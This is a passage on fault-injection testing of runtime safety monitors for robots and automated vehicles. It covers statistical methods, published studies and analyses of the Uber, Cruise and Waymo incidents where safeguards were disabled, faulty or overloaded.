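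$$\text{protection kept} = \frac{H_{absent} - H_{degraded}}{H_{absent} - H_{healthy}}.$$

A degraded shield with collisions in 46% of episodes would have kept about half of its safety benefit. The score can fall below zero because a badly set filter can do worse than no filter.

The tester has to define a collision before starting. When the same study counted only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard, the rates fell to 53.9% and 13.2%. The shield prevented 58% of collisions by the wider definition and 76% by the narrower one.

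Using the same starting conditions and random seeds in every version makes small differences easier to detect. *PA-SaR* (2026), which simulates search-and-rescue robots, used 250 matched runs at each noise level. Collisions increased when the limit on measurement noise rose from 0.2 to 0.4 (p = 0.0039). Only runs whose outcome changed count towards that p-value, so nine runs that collided only at the higher noise level, with none changing the other way, would be enough to produce it.

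Tests of combined faults come last and need their own controls, such as the runs with noise but no delay in the swarm study by Mikołajczyk and colleagues.

### Reading the severity curve

The tester should plot harm, lost availability and time to intervention separately against the severity of the fault. Harm is the least informative at first, because it can stay at zero until the spare time runs out. Time to intervention changes from the first step, and so does the gap left when the warehouse vehicle stops, which shrinks by 2 cm for every extra 10 ms of lag. A few runs at small delays are enough to plot the gap against the lag, extend the line to zero and predict the delay at which contact begins. Most of the remaining runs should test delays near that point, in smaller steps.

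Averages can hide the threshold even then. Suppose a scanner fault adds lag before the scan gets its time stamp, so the vehicle's check on data age can't detect it. The other stages typically take 75 ms, and the wait for the next scan is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 100 ms. A run ends in contact if its total lag exceeds 250 ms.

| Hidden lag added | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|
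| 75 ms or less | 0% |
| 100 ms | 25% |
| 125 ms | 50% |
| 150 ms | 75% |
| 175 ms or more | 100% |

Plotting each run against its own total lag shows a step at 250 ms. The averages instead rise steadily over 100 ms, which makes the failure look graceful.

Mixing scenarios has a similar effect. *When and How Severely* (2026) added noise to the camera images of learned driving models and measured how much they could tolerate in each scenario. The models tolerated noise up to a level of 70 when making decisions at stop signals and intersections, but only up to 50 in lane keeping. However, 11.8% of the failures at stop signals and 8.8% of those at intersections were severe, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. A single noise limit for all driving would hide both differences, and separate limits without a measure of severity would make stop signals look safer than lane keeping.

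Pooling results can also hide the few conditions in which a filter fails. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), all 720 runs without a safety filter had collisions, and none of the same runs with the filter did. Across all the study's experiments, drones overlapped in 5 of the main controller's 21,088 runs, or 0.02%. Four of these runs were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth had four times the usual noise. In all five, the filter had repeatedly found no safe move and had to pick the least bad one. Someone planning to fly 300 drones through a narrow gap needs the failure rate in traffic jams, which the pooled figure doesn't give.

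### How many clean runs are enough

If the true failure rate is $p$ per run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the runs leave plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By themselves, the swarm study's 30 collision-free runs with held noise therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 clean runs, and below 0.1% takes 3,000. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so one collision in 300 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%.

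The rule holds only if the runs are independent. If the layout of an aisle largely decides the outcome, 300 repeats in one aisle with slightly different sensor noise count as far fewer than 300 independent runs. The bound also applies only to the mix of faults and scenes that the tester sampled.

### Random faults and targeted ones

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early tool that tests automated driving by corrupting a simulated car's sensor data, hardware, message timing or neural network. The tool reports violations and accidents per kilometre, the share of trips completed, and the time from the fault to the first traffic violation, which is how long the system has to correct itself. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds, sharply increased violations.

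The team's later tool, DriveFI, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. According to *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no safety hazard. Many faults disappeared because the software recalculated its commands 60 to 100 times a second, and smoothing removed others.

DriveFI then searched for dangerous moments. It computes the car's spare distance, which is how far the car can travel without hitting anything minus its stopping distance. A fault is critical if the spare distance is positive before the fault and predicted to be zero or less after it. In one example, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced the spare distance from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, and the car crashed.

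DriveFI's search took under four hours to pick 561 faults from a list of 98,400 that would have taken 615 days to test one by one. Of these 561, 460 caused real hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. The random campaign had put the hazard rate below 0.06% by the 3/n rule. But 5,000 random draws from DriveFI's list would have included about 23 of the 460 hazardous faults, so the random campaign must have drawn mostly on other faults, such as single-bit errors in the processor, and its low hazard rate was not evidence about the faults on the list.

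A tester can use the same search on a monitor by injecting the fault when the fallback has the least time to spare. This finds weak points but does not measure a failure rate. For example, 82% of the faults DriveFI chose were hazardous, but the percentage could be different for faults in service.

### Stress tests of humanoid safety filters

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, from May 2026, is a rare study that injects faults into the monitor itself. SPARK is a benchmark for safe humanoid control, and the study used its simulated Unitree G1 robot, which had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles. Just before each filter computed its safety conditions, the researchers either added random error to the distances it received, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, or replaced them with data up to 10 steps old. Neither fault changed the simulated world. In separate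 tests, the researchers varied the number of obstacles.

Harm here is the number of time steps the robot spent in contact with an obstacle, so one long contact can count for hundreds.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles | With noisy distances | With old distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 | Fairly stable | Similar to most others |
| Potential field (PFM) | 0 | 258 | 646 | Sharp rise at low and medium noise | Fewest collision steps |
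| Sliding mode (SMA) | 0 | 168 | 96 | Moderate rise | Similar to most others |
| SSS, a safe-set method | 0 | 164 | 136 | Fairly stable | Similar to most others |
| Safe set algorithm (SSA) | 166 | 314 | 294 | Comparatively safe | Most collision steps at the longest delay |

The potential-field filter was among the worst under noise and the best under delay, so a single robustness score can't rank these filters. The study doesn't test why, but one likely reason is that this filter pushes the robot away from obstacles directly, so random errors in distance become random pushes. Delay matters less when the obstacles stand still, because old distances are wrong only by as much as the robot has moved. Filters that look equally good here could differ much more around walking people.

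Chance may also explain part of the reshuffling. Full benchmark runs often took several hours per seed, so the researchers ran few of them. The sliding-mode filter's drop from 168 to 96 collision steps when the number of obstacles doubled is hard to explain except by chance. Some filters also repeatedly reported that their safety conditions had no solution. The researchers did not count these reports, but a tester should, because the swarm results suggest that they come just before the filter fails.

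### Removing parts of a monitor

Another way to degrade a monitor is to switch off one check at a time. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) does this with GUARDIAN, a monitor for robots that a person controls through brain signals. A decoder guesses from the signals whether the user wants the robot to grasp, release, move or rotate. GUARDIAN halts the robot if the guess is too uncertain (the entropy check), the signal contains too much muscle noise, the guesses flip too quickly, or the planned action is impossible or unsafe. The data came from 5,184 trials with nine people.

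The study's "safety rate" is the share of trials in which the monitor halted a wrong guess or allowed a correct one. The ranges cover four decoders.

| Monitor | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94–97% |
| No check for flipping guesses | 93–95% |
| No muscle-noise check | 92–93% |
| No check of the plan | 91–93% |
| No entropy check | 85–87% |
| No correction for overconfidence | 82–89% |
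| Confidence threshold only | 71–78% |

A safety rate combines misses with needless halts, but the published figures are enough to separate them. The decoder called EEGNet guessed wrongly in 54% of trials. The complete monitor halted 52.3% of trials and made the wrong decision in 5.8%. It must therefore have let through wrong guesses in about 3.8% of all trials and halted about 2% needlessly, which means it missed 7% of wrong guesses. Since any failed check halts the robot, removing a check can only reduce halts, so all the new errors must be misses. Without the entropy check, the miss rate therefore rises to between 20% and 24% for EEGNet, and from 3–4% to about 20% for the other three decoders. The safety rate drops by only 7 to 12 points, while the miss rate becomes three to six times as high.

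Removing each of the four checks separately causes losses that total 12 to 23 points, depending on the decoder. Leaving only a confidence threshold causes a loss of 16 to 24 points. So the checks mostly catch different errors, and losing them one by one degrades the monitor gradually. However, the ablations only test removing checks completely. A check that stays on and wrongly approves everything would have the same effect on safety, but a health check for missing components would not detect it.

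### Perception errors at an intersection

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected errors between a simulated car's perception and its control software. The car had to cross an intersection through a gap between five cars with right of way. The study covers 9,661 runs with injection on and 8,695 with it off. About 1% of the runs without injection ended in a collision, so the odds ratios below are close to ratios of collision rates.

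| Injected error | Collision odds, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Angular error, all settings | 2.5 |
| 25° to the right | 7.2 |
| 25° to the left | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Delay, both settings | 1.8 |
| 0.29 s | 0.7 (not significant) |
| 0.58 s | 3.0 |
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |

The pooled figure for angular error averages a dangerous direction with a harmless one. The pooled figure for delay averages a 0.29-second delay, which did no detectable harm, with a 0.58-second delay, which tripled the odds. A threshold between the two delays would explain this difference, but so would a steep slope, and testing only two delays isn't enough to tell which is right.

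Nascimento and colleagues also varied the probability of an error. At 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, the odds ratios were 0.64, 1.00, 2.36, 3.47 and 8.53. Half the settings used a single draw at the start to decide whether the whole run had an error, so at 1%, about 99 in 100 of those runs had none. The apparent threshold just above 5% may therefore reflect how few runs had errors at the lower probabilities. The paper recommends that future studies report how many faults actually fired.

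Healthy runs can differ from injected runs for reasons other than the injected errors. In the single-draw runs, the car came 1.73 m closer to other vehicles on average than in the runs without injection. Only about 18% of the single-draw runs should have contained an error, so those runs would have had to come 9.5 m closer for errors alone to explain the average. That is impossible because the normal minimum distance was only 8.6 m. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the injection software itself. A tester can rule out an effect from the software by running the healthy version with the injector on and its severity set to zero.

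### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faults into a simulated car's high-level commands instead. The faulty commands caused no immediate danger but made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or run out of its travel budget. They specified each fault's type, starting location, duration, severity and expected hazard, which is a useful template for any injection test.

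In 108 runs per method, monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. All 30 remaining failures happened after the fallback had taken over, and in 21 of them the monitor had acted on time, so improving the fallback would have helped more than improving the monitor further.

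The study also shortened the monitor's look-ahead in stages, in effect testing progressively more severe faults in the monitor. Mission success was 73% with a look-ahead of eight or six steps and 72% with four, but fell to 54% with two and 52% with one.

Needless rejections ranged from 1% to 11% across these settings, but judging from the published values, each setting had only about six fault-free runs. Every mission succeeded at one setting, but with only six successes, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 39%.

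### Faults on real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the computer it would use in the car, while a simulator supplies the traffic. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports such tests with dropped camera frames. The table gives the share of manoeuvres completed.

| Frames dropped | Following a car | Sharp turn | Overtaking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
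| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% | 79.2% |

The failure rate for overtaking rises by roughly five percentage points for each 1% of frames dropped, which is gradual but far too steep for a road vehicle. At a 5% drop rate, the average success rate across manoeuvres is 89%, but overtaking fails a quarter of the time. Faults in the later stages of the software did more damage than faults in perception, because no later stage can correct a wrong steering or braking command.

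These tests are slow because each run takes about 12 minutes, including set-up. At one severity, 300 clean runs would take 60 hours and 3,000 would take 25 days. FaultGene uses a language model to write test scenarios that reproduce the effects of hardware faults, which cuts the estimated preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per fault type but doesn't shorten the runs. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres correctly but overestimated the completion rate for overtaking, the hardest case. At a 10% drop rate, 62% of overtaking manoeuvres were completed, compared with 55% in the original tests.

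### What simulation leaves out

A purely simulated test can miss variable computing times, scheduling delays and processor faults, all of which use up a delay budget. It also depends on how the tester models faults. Nascimento and colleagues built their perception errors from the simulator's record of every car's position and used a simple controller at one intersection, so they expect their method, but not the sizes of the effects, to carry over to other vehicles.

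Designers have to use service records to estimate how often dust, overload or a loose cable will occur in a particular warehouse, because injection campaigns cannot measure this. A low failure rate under random faults is also weak evidence of how the system will handle the deliberately chosen errors that Al-Eryani studied.

### A test plan for the warehouse vehicle

Every run uses a scripted encounter in which a soft dummy slides out from behind a shelf 1.5 m ahead and the test software makes the policy propose driving on. Without the monitor, every run should end in contact. If some don't, the encounter isn't dangerous enough to test the monitor. With a healthy monitor and the injector set to zero, about 1% of runs should end in contact, which is the monitor's usual miss rate.

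The tester then sweeps each fault in simulation:

1. Make the monitor's distances too long, in 2 cm steps up to 20 cm.
2. Add hidden lag before the time stamp, in 10 ms steps up to 200 ms.
3. Move the alarm threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation.
4. Drop 1% to 20% of scans at random, then remove all scans for 0.1 to 5 seconds.
5. Combine the faults in pairs, starting just below the severity at which each one alone causes harm.

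At ten seconds per run, 3,000 runs at each of about 100 settings would take 40 processors 21 hours. The tester counts needless stops in separate runs with an empty aisle. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in controlled environments, lists the evidence the tester should keep: the assumptions behind any proof, a trace of when the monitor activated, the results of the injected violations, the response times, and a check of the conditions in which the monitor is valid.

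Testers must set the pass criterion before they see the results. Zero contacts would be a poor choice, because a healthy monitor would fail it. Suppose the site's owner will tolerate an undetected fault that raises the share of unsafe actions the monitor lets through from 1% to 2%. The vehicle then passes at a given setting if no more than 47 of the 3,000 runs end in contact, which puts the true rate below 2% with 95% confidence. A healthy monitor would average 30 contacts and almost always pass. The vehicle must pass at every severity that could plausibly occur in service, with its self-checks running, and must make no more than one needless stop an hour.

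Suppose the scanner's manufacturer can't rule out 50 ms of hidden lag. At typical processing times, the total lag is at most 225 ms and the vehicle stops in time. When the processor is overloaded, the total can reach 280 ms, and 30% of encounters end in contact. If a tenth of encounters happen during overload, the overall contact rate rises from the usual 1% to about 4%, or roughly 120 contacts in 3,000 runs, and the vehicle fails the test. If the scanner also reports distances that are 10 cm too long, the vehicle can tolerate 50 ms less lag. The two faults together then cause contact in a quarter of runs even at typical processing times, when neither fault alone causes extra contacts.

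Slowing the vehicle from 2 to 1.8 m/s would fix this by raising the delay budget from 250 to 383 ms, or 328 ms with the distance error, which covers even the 280 ms case. After repeating the simulations at the new speed, the tester should make 30 runs with the real vehicle, with 50 ms of hidden lag and the processor deliberately overloaded. Thirty runs are too few to confirm a 2% limit, but enough to check the timings used in the simulation. The vehicle should stop at least 19 cm from the dummy whenever the monitor detects it. If it stops any closer, the real lag is longer or the brakes are weaker than in the simulation, and the tester must correct the model and repeat the sweep.

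## What happened when safeguards on automated vehicles were disabled or overloaded

Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of, and others have occurred on public roads. The three cases below involve a safeguard that a company switched off, a fallback that acted on an incorrect assessment of events, and human supervisors who received more requests than they could answer.

### Tempe, 2018: emergency braking switched off

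On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The standard Volvo has a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

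Uber had also limited its system's braking. The system classed a situation as an emergency if it required deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, without telling the operator that this delay had begun. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

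| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 mph | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | The label changes to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | The label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
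| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time the system changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. These label changes delayed its recognition of the danger by 4.4 seconds. The system also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

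The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the extra one-second pause mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. When the pause ended, only about 3.5 m remained, and even with full braking the car would still have hit at 36 mph.

Removing the pause alone would have achieved much less, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in place, immediate braking would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

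Volvo simulated what its disabled system would have done. The emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, the car would have hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

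Uber had removed its safeguards in stages, and no single step caused visible harm immediately. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, but most of those trips never needed the missing safeguards, so they revealed little about the danger. When a situation did need them, the failure was abrupt because every remaining response came too late.

### The human operator as a monitor

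With Volvo's braking off and Uber's braking restricted, the main safeguard was the human operator. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the six seconds before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

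The operator was looking away 34% of the time, which counts as monitor downtime in the sense used earlier for outages. If hazards arose at random and ended before the operator looked back up, the operator would miss at least 34% of them, however well they watched the rest of the time.

Human monitors can become less reliable when the policy they supervise improves. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are less likely to notice an automated system's failures when failures are rare. Suppose an improved policy makes 90% fewer unsafe proposals, but the operator relaxes and misses 34% of them instead of 5%. The number of unsafe actions that get through would then fall by only 32%.

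Uber could have noticed the problem because its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew from two people to one, who had to both watch the road and log events on a tablet. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that checks whether the driver is watching the road, much as a heartbeat check tests whether a software monitor is still running. The system chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

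### What is known about false braking

Uber said it added the one-second pause because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car.

That pattern would fit a false-braking problem but is not evidence of one, because the total does not separate needless braking from justified braking or from cases in which the test car was waiting at a light.

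After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps and then removed it. It reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, which leaves more time to check a hazard before braking. The result therefore doesn't show that a car at 45 mph could avoid false braking without the pause.

### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that moved the car

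On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the timelines from the investigation and the technical analysis. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

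| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but the system does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.6 m ahead of the Cruise car, the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The system sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the system records a side impact |
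| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a fallback component that selected whether the car would pull over or stay still after a collision, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The component wrongly classified the collision as a side impact when a person was under the front of the car, and selected pulling over.

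The car was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system looked for another place to stop. Exponent's account implies that the car would have stayed still if either the collision classification or the map had been correct.

The loss of safety was sudden because the component was choosing between two actions. An error in the pedestrian's estimated position switched the car from the right action to a harmful one, rather than making its response slightly worse. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so a check for crashed programs or missing messages would not have helped.

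The check that did stop the car was not designed to detect people. The trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the car entered a degraded mode and stopped. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Remote supervision could not have prevented the dragging, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping in the road may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly, though the investigation did not find this.

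Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is also open to dispute, because by Exponent's own calculation the car could still have avoided her by braking 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact. A computer should be able to react within that time, though it would have had to recognise the danger before she entered its lane.

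The sources have limits too. The law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM (Smith, 2024), and the firm did not assess the safety of Cruise's vehicles or operations. The published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. The sequence of events is well documented, but the judgements about what the car could reasonably have done are less certain.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests for confirmation

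Two years after Cruise's car moved without waiting for a person, Waymo cars waited too long for one during a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

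Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account, which has a sequence but no clock times:

1. The cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, as designed, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.
2. At some signals, a car asked for remote confirmation before it proceeded.
3. The power cut produced a spike in these requests, and a backlog formed.
4. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.
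5. City officials urged residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. Whether the service failed gradually or suddenly is therefore an inference, but queues of this kind usually have a sharp limit. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random and the time per answer varies in the way that standard queueing models assume, the average waits are:

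| Requests per minute | Average wait before someone answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds |
| 18 | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 50 seconds |
| 25 | No stable average: 7.5 minutes after half an hour, and still growing |

A remote-assistance team at half its maximum load can answer requests with almost no waiting, so its limit is hard to see on normal days and in small outages. Waymo says the same confirmation rules had worked in smaller outages. The December power cut affected many cars at once, so staffing based on the average number of requests from independent cars would have been far too low.

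Stalled cars can make the overload worse. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

The cars failed closed, stopping when no answer came. Stopping avoids entering an intersection on a doubtful judgement, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could cause a larger overload when emergency services most need clear roads.

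Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for confirmation. It began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

Fewer requests would shorten the queue but also remove some human checks. The loss of safety depends on how often a person corrects the car's choice, which Waymo has not published. If staff almost always approve, the checks add delay and little safety. If they reject one request in 50, removing 1,000 requests would let through about 20 decisions that a person would have stopped. Waymo could avoid this trade-off by having a car pull over before it asks for help, or by adding staff when an outage begins.

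### Recalls and investigations in 2026

Waymo issued several recalls in 2026 over how its cars handled unusual road conditions. One in June came after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two more (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

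In these cases, the cars failed to recognise or obey a restriction. The reports do not identify a monitor that was noisy, late or switched off, so they are weaker evidence about degraded safeguards than the three cases above. The hand-signal fault still matters for a power cut, because police directed traffic by hand at San Francisco intersections in December 2025. Cars that cross dark signals more decisively also need to obey officers directing traffic there.

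In another investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is examining whether a 2025 software recall stopped Waymo robotaxis from running school bus stop signs (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

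This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the fix had no effect. Waymo may have driven many more miles after that date than before, and publicity may have led more people to report incidents. Investigators need to know how many times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update, and how many of those times they passed it illegally.

### Why three incidents cannot give a failure rate

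This section includes its three main cases because something went wrong in each. The selection leaves out occasions when a degraded safeguard caused no harm and crashes in which the safeguards were working, so the cases can show how a failure happens but not how often failures happen.

Suppose investigators find that a safeguard was degraded in eight of ten crashes. If the safeguard is degraded for 80% of all miles driven, the crash rate is the same with and without the fault. If it is degraded for only 10% of miles, the crash rate is 36 times higher with the fault, but the crash reports alone would look the same in both cases.

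Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, so there were no autonomous miles with it on for comparison. Even if Uber had published records of every mile, they could not have shown how turning the braking off affected safety.

It is also hard to estimate a rate from a small number of events. Cruise estimated that the same defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles in total, and a single event over that distance is compatible with a true rate from about once in a million miles to once in 100 million. Cruise also used simulations and a review of past driving, but its range still spans a factor of ten.

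Sources differ on how many pedestrian injuries involved Cruise vehicles. The investigation report Cruise released describes the October crash as the first. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, lists five pedestrian collisions, three with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or types of driving, so neither can safely be divided by the five million miles to get an injury rate.

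The same NHTSA document mentions 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, more than 200 for every collision. Such reports could reveal a change in safety much sooner than injuries do, if companies recorded every conflict by the same definition. A useful reporting system would also collect data from uneventful driving:

| Data to report | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Miles and hours with each safeguard healthy, degraded or off | Comparing crash rates with and without the fault |
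| Unsafe proposals, interventions and later-confirmed misses | Estimating the unsafe-proposal rate and the miss rate |
| Hard braking, with a review of whether it was needed | Estimating the rate of false braking at each speed |
| Time and distance to spare at each intervention | Seeing a delay budget shrink before a crash |
| Remote requests per minute, staff on duty, waiting times and corrections | Finding the load at which supervision fails, and what each check is worth |
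| Software version, speed, lighting and type of road | Separating the effect of a fault from a change in conditions |

Companies would have to report these figures for all their driving, including days without an incident. Independent reviewers should also check a random sample of the raw recordings, because a monitor's logs will not show the hazards it missed.
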